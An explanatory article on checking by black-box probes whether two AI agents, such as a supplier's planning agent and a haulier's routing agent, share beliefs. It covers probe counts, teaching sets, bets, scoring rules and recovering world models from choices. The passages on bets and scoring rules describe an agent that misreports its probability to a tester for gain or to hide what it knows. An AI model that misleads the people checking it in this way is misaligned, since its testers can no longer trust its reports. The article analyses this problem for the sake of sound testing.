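# Testing whether two agents share beliefs by probing their behaviour, and what the probing costs

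## What it means to share a belief, and what a probe costs

Testing for shared beliefs means finding out whether two agents take the same view of some matter when neither can look inside the other. Here, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a trading program, or a language model with access to tools. A belief is a probability, or a model that yields predictions, on which the agent's answers and choices depend. An agent's world model is its whole set of connected beliefs about how its environment works. One agent, the tester, has only black-box access to the tested agent, so it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the internals. Economists, software testers, cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have all worked on versions of this problem.

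Suppose a medical supplier runs a planning agent that books refrigerated deliveries, and a haulage firm runs a routing agent that picks the vans and the roads. The two agents must agree on which depots are open, how much weight a van's tail lift can raise and how long the drive takes, or vaccine will sit on a loading dock in the sun. Firms already connect their agents in this way. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025, lets one company's agent hand a task to another's. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support the standard and that it is in production use in supply chains and financial services.

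The standard hides each agent's internal workings from the other. Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), lists what the delegating agent receives: a card with the other agent's skills and address, a task number, and the states the task passes through. The delegating agent doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that this protects private data and intellectual property. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), engineers at the data company Eon, who put three of their own agents behind the standard, report that it does not carry enough provenance for a second person to check an answer. So the planning agent can check only by asking and comparing the reply with what it would have said itself.

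### Three senses of "the same belief"

The planning agent asks whether depot 212 is open, and the routing agent says yes, which matches the planning agent's own records. Agreement between stated answers is the easiest kind to check, since it takes only one question per belief. However, the routing agent may take its answer from a list that the sales department maintains and choose its roads from a different file, in which depot 212 closed last month. Its answer would then match the planning agent's records, but its vans would never arrive at the depot. An agent's belief is what both its choices and its answers depend on, so matching answers are only partial evidence that two agents share a belief.

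A more demanding sense is behavioural equivalence, which means the two agents give the same outputs to every allowed probe. The allowed probes are all the inputs that the interface and its owner permit. They can include plain questions of fact, requests for an actual route, and hypothetical cases ("plan this trip as if the tunnel were shut"). An agent that states one belief but plans routes using another fails this standard when asked for a route through depot 212.

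The most demanding sense of sharing a belief is having the same internal state, where both agents store the same information in the same form and process it in the same way. Behavioural equivalence does not imply this. Suppose one agent computes drive times from a road map, while the other looks them up in a table made from the same map. Both agents give the same answer to every question about a drive time, so such questions cannot tell them apart.

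A tester with only black-box access can check some of these senses more fully than others. Stated answers can be observed directly. A single disagreement refutes behavioural equivalence, but to establish it the tester must ask every allowed question, know in advance that most differences cannot occur, or accept some risk of error. Different outputs can show that two deterministic agents have different internal states, but identical outputs can never show that the states are the same. Whether this last limit matters depends on what situations the agents will face later. The map and the table serve the supplier equally well until a bridge collapses. If the allowed probes include hypothetical closures, the tester can find the difference beforehand. Otherwise, the supplier will first learn of it when a van arrives late.

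### What the tester pays for each probe

A probe is one input that the tester sends to the tested agent, together with the output the agent returns. A test is a set of probes with a rule for turning the outputs into a verdict. A wrong verdict is either a miss, which overlooks a difference between two agents, or a false alarm, which reports a difference that does not exist. Probe complexity is the number of probes the tester needs to keep the rates of both errors below stated limits.

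False alarms cannot arise when both agents are deterministic, the messages arrive intact and every probe starts from the same point, because then a single disagreement proves a difference. They do arise with agents that answer partly at random, as language models usually do. An earlier probe can also change the starting point. If it mentioned a closed bridge, the routing agent may avoid that bridge in every later answer, and the tester would then be comparing an agent that has been told about the closure with one that has not. A reset prevents this by returning the tested agent to its starting state between probes. A2A has something close to a reset. Ghumare shows that a client continues a conversation by reusing its context number, so a client can try to start afresh by leaving the old number out. But the tester cannot see the agent's memory and has to trust that it has kept nothing from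 the earlier exchange.

Each probe costs money if the owner charges per request or the tester pays for the computing. Probes also take time, and they vary widely in how much. Ghumare contrasts a five-second answer with a twenty-minute research job, both ordinary requests under the same protocol. Probes use bandwidth too, which matters little for a yes or no but a good deal when a probe carries a long document or the tester keeps asking whether a slow job has finished. A tester that asks every ten seconds during a twenty-minute job sends 120 extra requests for one probe.

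Probing also reveals information about both agents. Each reply discloses a little of the tested agent's world model, and with enough replies the tester can reconstruct the part that the haulage firm meant to keep private. The tester's questions show at least what it is unsure of or cares about. For example, a supplier that asks forty questions about cold-storage capacity near one town largely reveals where it plans to expand.

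### How many random probes catch a difference

Take two deterministic agents and a way of drawing questions at random. Let *d* be the fraction of questions on which their answers differ, or more exactly the probability that a randomly drawn question is one of those. A single random probe lands on a point of agreement, and so reveals nothing, with probability 1 − *d*. If the tester draws each question independently of the others, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that *n* probes all miss the difference is

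(1 − *d*)^*n*.

To reduce this chance to a small value *m*, the tester needs *n* to be at least ln *m* / ln(1 − *d*). For small *d*, the denominator is about −*d*, so *n* must be at least about ln(1/*m*)/*d*. For a 99% chance of detection (*m* = 1%), this is roughly 4.6/*d*. The table gives the exact numbers and the time needed to send the probes one after another at the two speeds mentioned above.

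| Fraction of questions on which the agents differ | Probes for a 99% chance of detection | Time at 5 seconds each | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | under 4 minutes | about 15 hours |
| 0.01 | 459 | 38 minutes | over 6 days |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | over 6 hours | 64 days |
| 0.000001 | about 4.6 million | about 9 months | about 175 years |

Software testers have used this formula for decades, with "the program fails" in place of "the agents disagree". Hamlet and Taylor's *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent tests as 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*, where θ is the failure rate. According to the paper, 99% confidence in a very reliable program takes about 4.6 million successful tests, which by the formula corresponds to a failure rate of one in a million. Menzies and Cukic's *Intelligent Testing can be Very Lazy*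 (1999) marks the figure of 4,603 on a plot of the same curve and credits it to Hamlet and Taylor.

The number of probes needed does not depend on how many possible questions there are: 459 random probes give a 99% chance of catching a one-in-a-hundred difference, whether there are a thousand questions or a billion billion. Raising confidence adds fewer probes than looking for a much rarer difference. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of catching a one-in-a-thousand difference increases the number of probes by half, from 4,603 to 6,905, while looking for a difference ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten. A test sized for a common difference is close to worthless for finding a much rarer one. The 44 probes that suffice for a one-in-ten difference will miss a one-in-a-thousand difference about 96 times in 100.

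The 99% is the chance that the test would have caught a difference of the stated size, had there been one. The probability that the agents agree once they have passed is a different number, because it also depends on how likely a difference was beforehand. Suppose the agents either agree perfectly or disagree on exactly one question in a thousand. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a difference after 4,603 probes that find none is about 1%. If nine in ten routing agents on the market have the flaw, that chance is about 8%.

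The word "fraction" can also mislead, because the fraction depends on the mix of questions. Hamlet and Taylor assume that the tests come from the "operational distribution", the mix of inputs that the program receives in daily use, and they insist that only such tests support confidence in daily performance. Suppose the two agents disagree only about mountain roads in snow. That might be one question in a thousand over a year's traffic, but one in a hundred in January. A planning agent that draws its probes from the year's records but works in January has measured the wrong *d*, and it cannot tell this from the formula.

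### How the possible differences set the price

So far the tester has known nothing about where a disagreement might lie. Often it knows something, and then the count can fall dramatically.

Take the tail lift. Both agents believe that it raises pallets up to some whole number of kilograms and no heavier, and pallets weigh between 1 and 1,000 kilograms. The planning agent puts the limit at 600. It asks about 600 and hears yes, then asks about 601 and hears no. If the routing agent follows any cut-off rule at all, the cut-off must be at 600, and the two agents agree about all 1,000 weights. Two probes have done the work of a thousand. (Had the planning agent started with no opinion and merely wanted to learn the other's limit, it would have needed up to ten, halving the range each time. Confirming a belief is cheaper than discovering one.)

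There are also 1,000 depots. The planning agent believes that all of them are open and wants to know whether the routing agent believes the same or thinks that one is closed. A yes for depot 1 shows nothing about depot 2, so confirming that the agents agree about every depot takes all 1,000 probes. Choosing depots at random helps very little. A tester that never repeats a question needs 990 probes for a 99% chance of finding a single disagreement, and one that allows repeats needs 4,603, as shown in the table.

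The gap arises because a well-chosen probe eliminates more rivals in one case than in the other. The number of possibilities is the same in both. There are 1,001 cut-off rules, counting the rule that refuses every pallet, and 1,001 depot beliefs, counting "all open" and one belief for each single closure.

Goldman and Kearns gave this idea its general form in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992; journal version 1995). They imagined a helpful teacher who picks labelled examples so that a learner can work out a rule. Let *C* be the set of rules that might be in force, each of which assigns yes or no to every question, and let *c* be one of them. A teaching sequence for *c* is a list of questions with their correct answers that fits *c* and no other rule in *C*. Later papers, including *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023), call this list a teaching set. The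 teaching dimension of *C* is the length of the shortest such list for whichever rule in *C* needs the most examples.

The same teaching sets can be used for testing. A tester that holds belief *c*, and knows that the other agent's belief is in *C*, asks that agent the questions in a teaching set for *c* and compares the replies with its own answers. If they all match, the two beliefs are certain to be the same. No shorter list of questions can guarantee this, because some other belief in *C* would give the same answers.

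The depots are the worst case. Goldman and Kearns point out that no class can need more examples than its number of rules minus one. They use a class of the same shape as the depots, one rule without exceptions plus one rule for each possible exception, which reaches that limit. They also prove that after removing one well-chosen rule from any class that reaches the limit, one example is enough to identify any rule that remains. With the depots, the rule to remove is "all open". If both firms know that exactly one depot is shut for repairs, and the planning agent thinks it is number 417, a single question about 417 settles whether the routing agent thinks so too.

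Testing cut-offs on several quantities at once still takes few probes. Suppose the haulage firm accepts a load only if its weight and its storage temperature both lie between fixed limits, so that the acceptable loads form a rectangle. Goldman and Kearns place two probes just inside opposite corners of the rectangle. From each corner, they then place one probe per quantity just outside the limit for that quantity. For *k* quantities that makes 2 + 2*k* probes, which is six for weight and temperature and 22 for ten quantities, however finely the firm measures them.

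All of this depends on *C*. Suppose the routing agent has the correct limit of 600 kilograms but also has a corrupted entry that makes it refuse pallets of exactly 417 kilograms. It passes the two-probe test but still disagrees with the planning agent. The tester is also relying on a belief about which differences are possible, and the two probes do not check that belief.

Researchers disagree about how much regularity a tester may assume. Menzies and Cukic call the large figures from the formula gross overestimates, because the formula doesn't account for the structure of the system being tested. They cite a study of an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) in which 355 days of use produced only 857 different inputs, and 26 well-chosen inputs covered 99% of the others. This is good evidence that the questions that come up in practice are few and similar, but weaker evidence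 about the answers, because a corrupted entry can change the answer to one input without changing the answer to another that is almost identical.

Hamlet and Taylor doubted that careful selection helps much by itself. They examined partition testing, in which the tester sorts the questions into groups that should behave alike and samples every group. In one case, taken from earlier work by Duran and Ntafos, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 tests spread over 25 groups. Sorting clearly helped only when the tester already had reason to suspect particular groups. I see no conflict with the two-probe test, which works because the tester knows the shape of the rule, and sorting the questions into groups does not provide that knowledge.

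Finding the right probes also takes work. Goldman and Kearns show that finding a shortest teaching sequence is a covering problem, in which each question eliminates some of the rival rules and the tester wants the fewest questions that together eliminate them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of rules grows, but a simple greedy method (always ask the question that eliminates the most surviving rivals) comes within a logarithmic factor of the shortest list. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* assumes that even an ideally systematic tester spends a fixed amount of time on analysis for every test it selects, and finds that above a certain amount random testing is more efficient. A week of analysis to avoid 4,603 random probes is not worthwhile if each probe takes five seconds, because they would all finish in an afternoon, but it is worthwhile if each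 takes twenty minutes, because they would then take about nine weeks.

Well-chosen probes also reveal the most to the agent being tested. A routing agent that receives only questions about 600 and 601 kilograms can infer both the planning agent's limit and the pair of answers that would pass the test. A supplier that does not trust the haulage firm could mix the two questions with forty about random weights, but it would then have to send 42 probes instead of two.

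## Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices

Matching answers are only partial evidence of a shared belief, so a tester can also look at choices. The tester can give the agent a decision, observe what it chooses and infer the probability that would have led to that choice. How precisely the tester can infer this probability depends on the decision.

### A decision that hides most beliefs

The standard example in research on planning is the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The agent loses 100 points if it opens that door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen at the doors, which loses it 1 point. In the one-step version the agent acts only once, so it can't use what it hears, and listening only lets it leave both doors shut for a loss of 1 point.

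Let *p* be the agent's probability that the tiger is behind the left door. On average, opening the left door earns 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*, opening the right door earns 110*p* − 100, and listening earns −1. The left door is therefore the best choice only if *p* is below 0.1, and the right door only if *p* is above 0.9. An agent with any belief in between listens. Two agents with *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8 disagree about which door probably hides the tiger, but both listen, so a tester can't tell them apart by repeating the experiment.

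To tell the two agents apart, the tester has to change the decision, for example by raising the penalty for listening. If the penalty is *c* points, an agent listens only when *p* lies between (10 + *c*)/110 and (100 − *c*)/110. At a penalty of 23 points, that range shrinks to 0.3–0.7, so the agent at 0.2 opens the left door and the agent at 0.8 opens the right one.

The tester can also give both agents the same new information and let them choose again. Suppose a growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time, and each agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that the tiger is on the left, then makes the one-step decision again. After a growl on the right, the agent at 0.2 drops to about 0.04 and opens the left door, while the agent at 0.8 drops only to about 0.41 and keeps listening.

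### Beliefs that make no difference to behaviour

Many beliefs lead to the same choice, which is convenient for an agent that only wants to predict what another will do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) developed a planning framework in which each agent models the others, including their beliefs. They found that an agent with these models does at least as well as one without them, and usually better. But a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and agents can have beliefs about each other's beliefs, so there are infinitely many models to consider.

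Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) made the number of models finite by grouping those that are behaviourally equivalent. They could then compute complete optimal plans, which they illustrated with a tiger problem for several agents. The one-step problem above has three groups: beliefs below 0.1, beliefs above 0.9 and everything in between. *Speeding Up Exact Solutions of Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Action Equivalence* also groups models that prescribe the same action at a single step. The planner then has to update the groups as time passes, since agents at 0.2 and 0.8, for example, belong together before the growl but not after it.

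Discarding models that predict the same behaviour as another can greatly shorten the list of candidates. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, simulated a classroom where a bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another pupil looks on. The bully has to predict the teacher's response, which depends on how much weight she gives to each of the three pupils. If the weights go up in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 66 possible teachers. Each can respond in seven ways to each of four situations (the bully attacks or doesn't, and the onlooker laughs or doesn't), so there are 7^4 = 2,401 possible punishment policies. Pynadath and Marsella computed the policy each teacher would choose, and kept a teacher on the list only if her policy differed from all those already there. They repeated this for 66 types of bully. The final list had four teachers for eight of those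 types and five for the other 58. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, only eight policies appeared.

A tester working for the bully would therefore need at most four probes, one for each situation, to learn everything about the teacher that matters to him. The teachers within a group still differ in how much they care about each pupil, though, and a decision outside the simulation, such as whom to take on a school trip, might bring the difference out. (These 66 models differ in what the teacher wants, but the procedure works in the same way for models that differ in what she believes.)

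Pynadath and Marsella also tried coarser groupings. One puts together teachers who behave differently but leave the bully equally well off, and another allows him a small fixed loss. A supplier could likewise group two routing beliefs if the van would take different roads under each but reach the depot at the same time. Grouping by behaviour alone can also be too coarse, because a teacher might prefer being liked to being feared even if her pupils obey her equally in both cases.

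### Bets and scores

A tester can find the probability itself by offering bets. Suppose a ticket pays one euro if it rains tomorrow. An agent whose probability of rain is *p* expects to gain *p* − *q* by buying the ticket at price *q*, so an agent that maximises its expected money buys whenever *q* is below *p*. The tester first offers a price of 0.5, then keeps offering the midpoint of the range where *p* could still lie. The table shows the answers of an agent whose probability is 0.3.

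| Price of the ticket | Agent's choice | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | refuses | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | buys | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | refuses | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | refuses | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | buys | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 0.296875 | buys | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |
| 0.3046875 | refuses | 0.296875 to 0.3046875 |

Each bet halves the range of probabilities the agent might hold, so seven bets narrow it to 1/128 and ten to less than a thousandth. Checking whether the agent holds a particular probability takes fewer bets than finding its probability from scratch. A tester whose own probability is 0.3 can offer tickets at 0.29 and 0.31. If the agent buys the first and refuses the second, its probability is within 0.01 of the tester's.

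Inferring a whole world model takes many more bets. Ten roads can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations, and the agent may give each combination any probability as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The tester therefore has to measure 1,023 probabilities, which takes 7,161 bets at seven bets each. If the tester knows that the agent treats the roads as independent, ten probabilities and 70 bets are enough.

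Successive bets also give the agent a reason to lie. In the table, the agent buys three tickets and expects to gain about 7 cents in total. If it knows how the tester sets the prices, it can gain more by refusing the ticket at 0.25, even though that ticket is a good buy. The next price is then 0.125, and the four after that are also below 0.25. The agent buys all five tickets and expects to gain about 49 cents, and the tester concludes that the agent's probability is just under 0.25.

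The tester can remove this incentive by asking the agent for its highest acceptable price *r* before drawing a price at random between 0 and 1. The agent buys the ticket if the price drawn is below *r*. Adding up *p* − *q* over all prices *q* from 0 to *r* gives an expected gain of *pr* − *r*²/2, which is largest when *r* = *p*. The agent does best by answering truthfully because its answer does not affect the price drawn.

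A scoring rule has the same effect without any tickets. The agent reports a probability *r*, the tester waits to see whether it rains, and the agent then pays a penalty that depends on the report and the weather. With the squared-error score, also known as the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if it rains and *r*² if it stays dry. For an agent whose true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

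*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *r* = *p*, so any other report raises the expected penalty. A rule with this property is called proper. The expected penalty equals *p* minus twice the expected gain from the randomly priced ticket, so the score amounts to a bet at every price at once.

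Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the agent's report and the outcome, which is 1 − *r* if it rains and *r* if it doesn't. The expected penalty is *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*). An agent with any probability above 0.5 minimises this by reporting 1, so the tester can't distinguish an agent at 0.6 from one at 0.9, as in the tiger problem.

One report under a proper scoring rule replaces a series of bets, but the incentive to be exact is weak. An agent whose probability is 0.3 but who reports 0.4 loses only (0.1)² on average, or one cent if the full penalty is a euro. A haulage firm could easily accept that loss to hide what it knows about its roads. An agent that dislikes risk also has a reason to move its report towards 0.5, where the penalty is the same whatever the weather. The tester can avoid this second problem by paying in chances to win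 a single prize, with a smaller penalty giving a better chance. Because the agent either wins the prize or doesn't, the best it can do is make winning as likely as possible.

### When money is worth more in the rain

Rewarding the agent with chances to win a prize does not help if the prize is worth more to it in one kind of weather. Suppose the haulage firm has to compensate its customers when rain makes its vans late. A euro is worth more to the firm on a wet day, so it has a reason to buy rain tickets even when it thinks rain is unlikely.

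Suppose agent A gives rain a probability of 1/3 and values money twice as much when it rains, while agent B gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values money equally in both cases. A bet that brings in *x* euros if it rains and *y* if it stays dry, where either can be negative, is worth (1/3)(2*x*) + (2/3)*y* = (2/3)(*x* + *y*) to A and (1/2)(*x* + *y*) to B. A's figure is always 4/3 of B's, so the two agents rank all bets in the same order and accept the same ones. If they are asked for the probability of rain and paid according to the squared-error score, both report 1/2.

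In the tiger problem, a better-chosen decision separated the two agents. No number of bets can separate A and B here, because their choices depend only on each probability multiplied by the value of money in that case. New evidence doesn't help either. Suppose both agents see a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. A's probability of rain rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and B's from 1/2 to 2/3, but A still values money twice as much in the rain, so both will now pay up to 2/3 for a ticket.

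An agent has state-dependent utility when the value it places on a prize depends on the state of the world that the bet is about. The economist Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation cannot separate an agent's tastes from its beliefs in such cases. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) uses currencies to show that the inferred beliefs depend on which prizes are assumed to have a constant value. Suppose a euro buys one dollar if tomorrow is dry and two dollars if it rains. An agent that pays up to half a euro for a ticket worth one euro in the rain will pay at most a third of a dollar for a ticket worth one dollar in the rain. These preferences are consistent, but they imply that the agent's probability of rain is 1/2 if euros have the constant value and 1/3 if dollars do.

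The tester also has to assume that the stakes are worth the same to the agent in every state the bet is about, or know the ratio of their values between states. Savage's classic theorem, which derives a unique probability from an agent's preferences, depends on an assumption of this kind. If the tester knew that A values money twice as much when it rains as when it doesn't, it could halve A's betting odds on rain from 1:1 to 1:2, which gives a probability of 1/3. Arrow solved the problem by assuming that the probabilities of the states are objective. That works for an economist studying tastes, but not for a tester trying to find out the agent's probability.

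The tester can ignore the difference between A and B if they will only ever make bets of this sort, but it matters once their circumstances change. Suppose both haulage firms take out insurance against late deliveries, so that money is now worth the same to A in any weather. A will then pay only a third of a euro for a rain ticket, while B will still pay half. A supplier that had recorded both agents as believing 1/2 would wrongly expect A to pay half too. The difference also matters if the supplier passes the recorded probability on to someone who has no vans on the road.

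### Beliefs about how others reason

One way around the problem is to know what the agent wants before the test begins. In game theory, a game's description includes each player's preferences, so choices can reveal beliefs without this ambiguity. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, proved a result of this kind for beliefs about whether other players are rational, such as "Anna believes that Ben is rational" or "Anna believes that Ben believes that Carl is rational". Anna's belief hierarchy consists of all her beliefs of this form, however long the chain. Under their simplified definition, a rational player never makes a choice if some other choice would be better whatever the others do.

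Their example is a guessing game for three players. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and tries to get as close as possible to two thirds of the average of the other two numbers. That target is at most 6⅔, so a rational player never picks more than 7. If she believes the other two are rational, she expects them to pick at most 7 too. Her target is then at most 4⅔, so she picks no more than 5. Each further level of belief allows another round of this reasoning. The table shows the highest number a rational player may still pick after each round.

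| What the player believes about the other two | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are rational, and everyone believes this, and so on | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One shares these beliefs with her, and the other may pick anything | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both are rational and trust each other, but think that she may pick anything | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

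The theorem is that two players have the same belief hierarchy if and only if, in every game, they have the same set of choices left when elimination ends. One direction is straightforward, since equal hierarchies allow the same eliminations in each round. To prove the other, Shi and Naumov take two different hierarchies, find a length at which some belief belongs to only one of them, and build a game for that length in which the remaining choices differ.

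For this kind of belief, two agents are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they have the same belief, which is not true in the tiger problem. But the theorem requires agreement in every game, and a tester can play only a finite number. In the game above, a player whose beliefs support exactly five rounds of reasoning and one whose beliefs support any number of rounds both pick 1. Allowing numbers up to 100 would distinguish them, because five rounds then leave every number up to 13, while unlimited rounds still leave only 1. But a player whose beliefs support a few more rounds would pass that test too. The tester needs an upper limit on the depth of the other agent's beliefs before it can stop.

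The tester also sees only one choice, while the theorem compares whole sets of choices. If a player picks 2, the tester can rule out only the beliefs in the first row of the table, and if the player picks 1, the tester can't rule out any of the three rows. The tester also can't distinguish belief from ability in the models of limited reasoning that Shi and Naumov discuss, because a player who can manage only three rounds of reasoning acts like one who could manage more but believes that the others can't.

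### Recovering a world model from choices among goals

A tester can also settle what the agent wants by giving it a goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) used goals to recover an agent's model of how its actions change the world. Their environments have a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the probability of moving to each next state depends on the current state and that action. They define a world model as a table of estimates of these probabilities, one for every combination of state, action and next state.

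Suppose the tester wants to know the routing agent's probability *p* that a van on the coast road arrives on time. It gives the agent a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

- sound the horn, then drive the coast road 100 times and arrive on time at most *k* times;
- flash the lights, then drive the coast road 100 times and arrive on time more than *k* times.

The agent's first move commits it to one of the two options, which shows which one it treats as more likely to succeed. When *k* is small, the agent flashes the lights, because it is more likely to succeed by arriving on time more than *k* times. When *k* is close to 100, it sounds the horn. The agent switches when *k* passes the median number of on-time arrivals, which is about 100*p*, so if it switches at 70, the tester estimates *p* at 0.7. The tester needs to see only the first move, so it can then stop the exercise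 and reset the agent without any van making the hundred trips.

Richens and colleagues raise *k* one step at a time, which takes up to a hundred probes. Repeatedly halving the range, as with the bets, takes seven. Their proof needs only two neighbouring values of *k* between which the first move changes from lights to horn, and halving always finds such a pair.

The accuracy depends on the number of trips in the goal and on how competent the agent is. Let *N* be the number of trips, and let *δ* be the agent's failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any goal in the test is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate is then at most

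√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − *δ*)) ).

(Richens and colleagues write the bound in terms of the number of steps in the goal, 2*N* + 1.) With *p* = 0.7, *N* = 100 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. Quadrupling the number of trips halves the bound and adds only two probes if the tester halves the range with each probe. For a nearly perfect agent and a long goal, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*N* + 1/*N*.

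The assumption about competence plays the same role as equal stakes did for the bets, but violating it causes less error. Suppose the agent cares twice as much about succeeding with the horn as with the lights. It will choose the horn even when that is only half as likely to succeed, which corresponds to a failure rate of 1/2. The bound is then 0.065 for 100 trips and 0.0065 for 10,000, so the effect of the bias shrinks as the goal covers more trips. With the rain tickets, a preference of the same size moved the apparent probability from 1/3 to 1/2, and no number of bets could correct it. The effect shrinks here because the goal counts many independent repetitions of one event. The number of on-time arrivals is almost certain to be close to *Np*, so a fixed bias has little effect. A separate bonus for every on-time arrival would add up as the number of trips grew, so its effect would not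 shrink.

Richens and colleagues measure competence in the real environment, so their procedure recovers the real probabilities, and the theorem shows that a competent agent must have encoded them in its behaviour. Two agents that are competent in the same environment must therefore roughly agree. If each agent's implicit estimate is within 0.048 of the truth, the two estimates are within 0.096 of each other, so a supplier with good evidence of both agents' performance could skip a separate test of their beliefs. To learn what an agent believes even if it is wrong, the tester has to assume that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound.

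Inferring beliefs from choices works poorly for rare events. If the coast road floods once in a thousand trips, a goal of 100 trips gives an error bound of about 0.003 even for a perfect agent, which is three times the probability of a flood. The agent could believe that the road never floods and still be perfectly competent at every goal of that length.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at goals that end after one step, its choices put no limits on the individual probabilities. To reach a state at the next step, the agent needs to know only which action makes that state most likely, not how likely it is. A one-step bet reveals more because the agent must compare the probability of winning with the bet's price.

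They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those with longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guaranteed bound did not apply to any of them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the theorem. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the result concerns averages. Even there, filling in the full table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries would take 14,000 probes, at seven per entry.

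The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that the probabilities never change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent does not choose at random. A routing agent breaks the first two assumptions, because it doesn't know about every closed road and its roads change with the season. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that no general agent is equally good at everything. It defines sets of goals whose best possible chance of success depends on only one entry in the table, so competence at those goals certifies only that entry. A supplier that sends everything along the coast road could therefore test the agent on just that road.

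A successful recovery shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method can also underestimate an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly with it, because the agent's poor choices make the bound loose.

### Testing preferences when the world model is shared

Earlier work studied the reverse problem, in which both agents know how the world works and the tester wants to know whether they want the same things. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) calls a robot aligned with a person if it acts in the best way according to the person's reward function, a rule that gives each state a score. The paper assumes that the robot is rational and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the colour of a square on a grid. If the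 robot will reveal its scores, the tester needs to ask about no more states than there are features. If the robot will only state which of two paths it prefers, a few well-chosen comparisons can be enough, and in one small grid world two comparisons were enough to verify any rational robot. A tester that can build its own environments and read the robot's complete policy in each needs only two of them to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. If the tester can only ask for actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that gives every state a score of zero may choose the right action during the test and a different one in the same state afterwards.

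## Detecting when a team's world models stop matching

The tests described so far check an agent once. But when agents work together for months, their world models can match at first and diverge later, for example when one agent hears that a depot has closed and the other doesn't. The agents need to notice this quickly, without constantly exchanging everything they believe.

Around 2000, researchers proposed two ways for agents to detect that their world models no longer match. In one, the agents send each other occasional probes and talk at length only when a probe shows a conflict. In the other, the agents watch what their teammates do and work out whether everyone is following the same plan.

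### Saying little until a probe shows a conflict

People who understand a job the same way can do it together with few words. When a surgeon holds out a hand, the nurse passes an instrument, and they need to discuss it only if it is the wrong one. Software agents could work the same way, using little bandwidth while their world models match and much more when they have to resolve a conflict.

Suppose the planning agent and the routing agent each hold 1,000 facts about depots, roads and vans. Sending the full list from one to the other every hour takes 100,000 messages in 100 hours. The planning agent could instead send five random probes an hour and ask for the full list only when a reply differs from its own answer. If the models stop matching once in those 100 hours, this takes 500 probes and one exchange of 1,000 facts, or about 1,500 messages.

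However, the agents may not notice a conflict immediately. If it affects one question in ten, an hourly check of five probes has about a 41% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.9^5), so the planning agent needs 2.4 checks on average. If it affects only one question in a thousand, the average is about 200 checks, or more than eight days. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on how many answers a typical conflict changes.

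The proposal appears to come from the software researcher Tim Menzies. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, listed his talk "Smaller, Faster Dialogues" in its schedule for a workshop on negotiation (AAAI, 1999). The contents list in AAAI's *Negotiation* adds "via Conversational Probing" to the title. *Agents Talking Faster* (Menzies, Cukic and Singh, 2000) followed, and its title suggests the same aim. In August 2000, the three researchers presented their mathematics in a set of slides, *Testing Systems That Change* (Menzies, Cukic and Singh, 2000). The slides are about finding faults in software, but the same calculation applies to finding conflicts between agents.

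### A world model as a graph

The calculation treats a world model as a graph whose nodes are statements. Some nodes are inputs, which a probe can assert directly. The others follow from their parents, the nodes that lead into them. An agent can believe an and-node if it believes all of the node's parents, and an or-node if it believes at least one of them. Some nodes contradict each other, such as "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed", and an agent can't believe both at once.

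A probe tells an agent to assume some of the inputs and checks whether it can reach a particular node from them. For example, the planning agent could tell the routing agent to assume that a van is free and the tunnel is open, then ask whether a delivery by noon is possible. If the planning agent gets a different answer from its own graph, the two models conflict.

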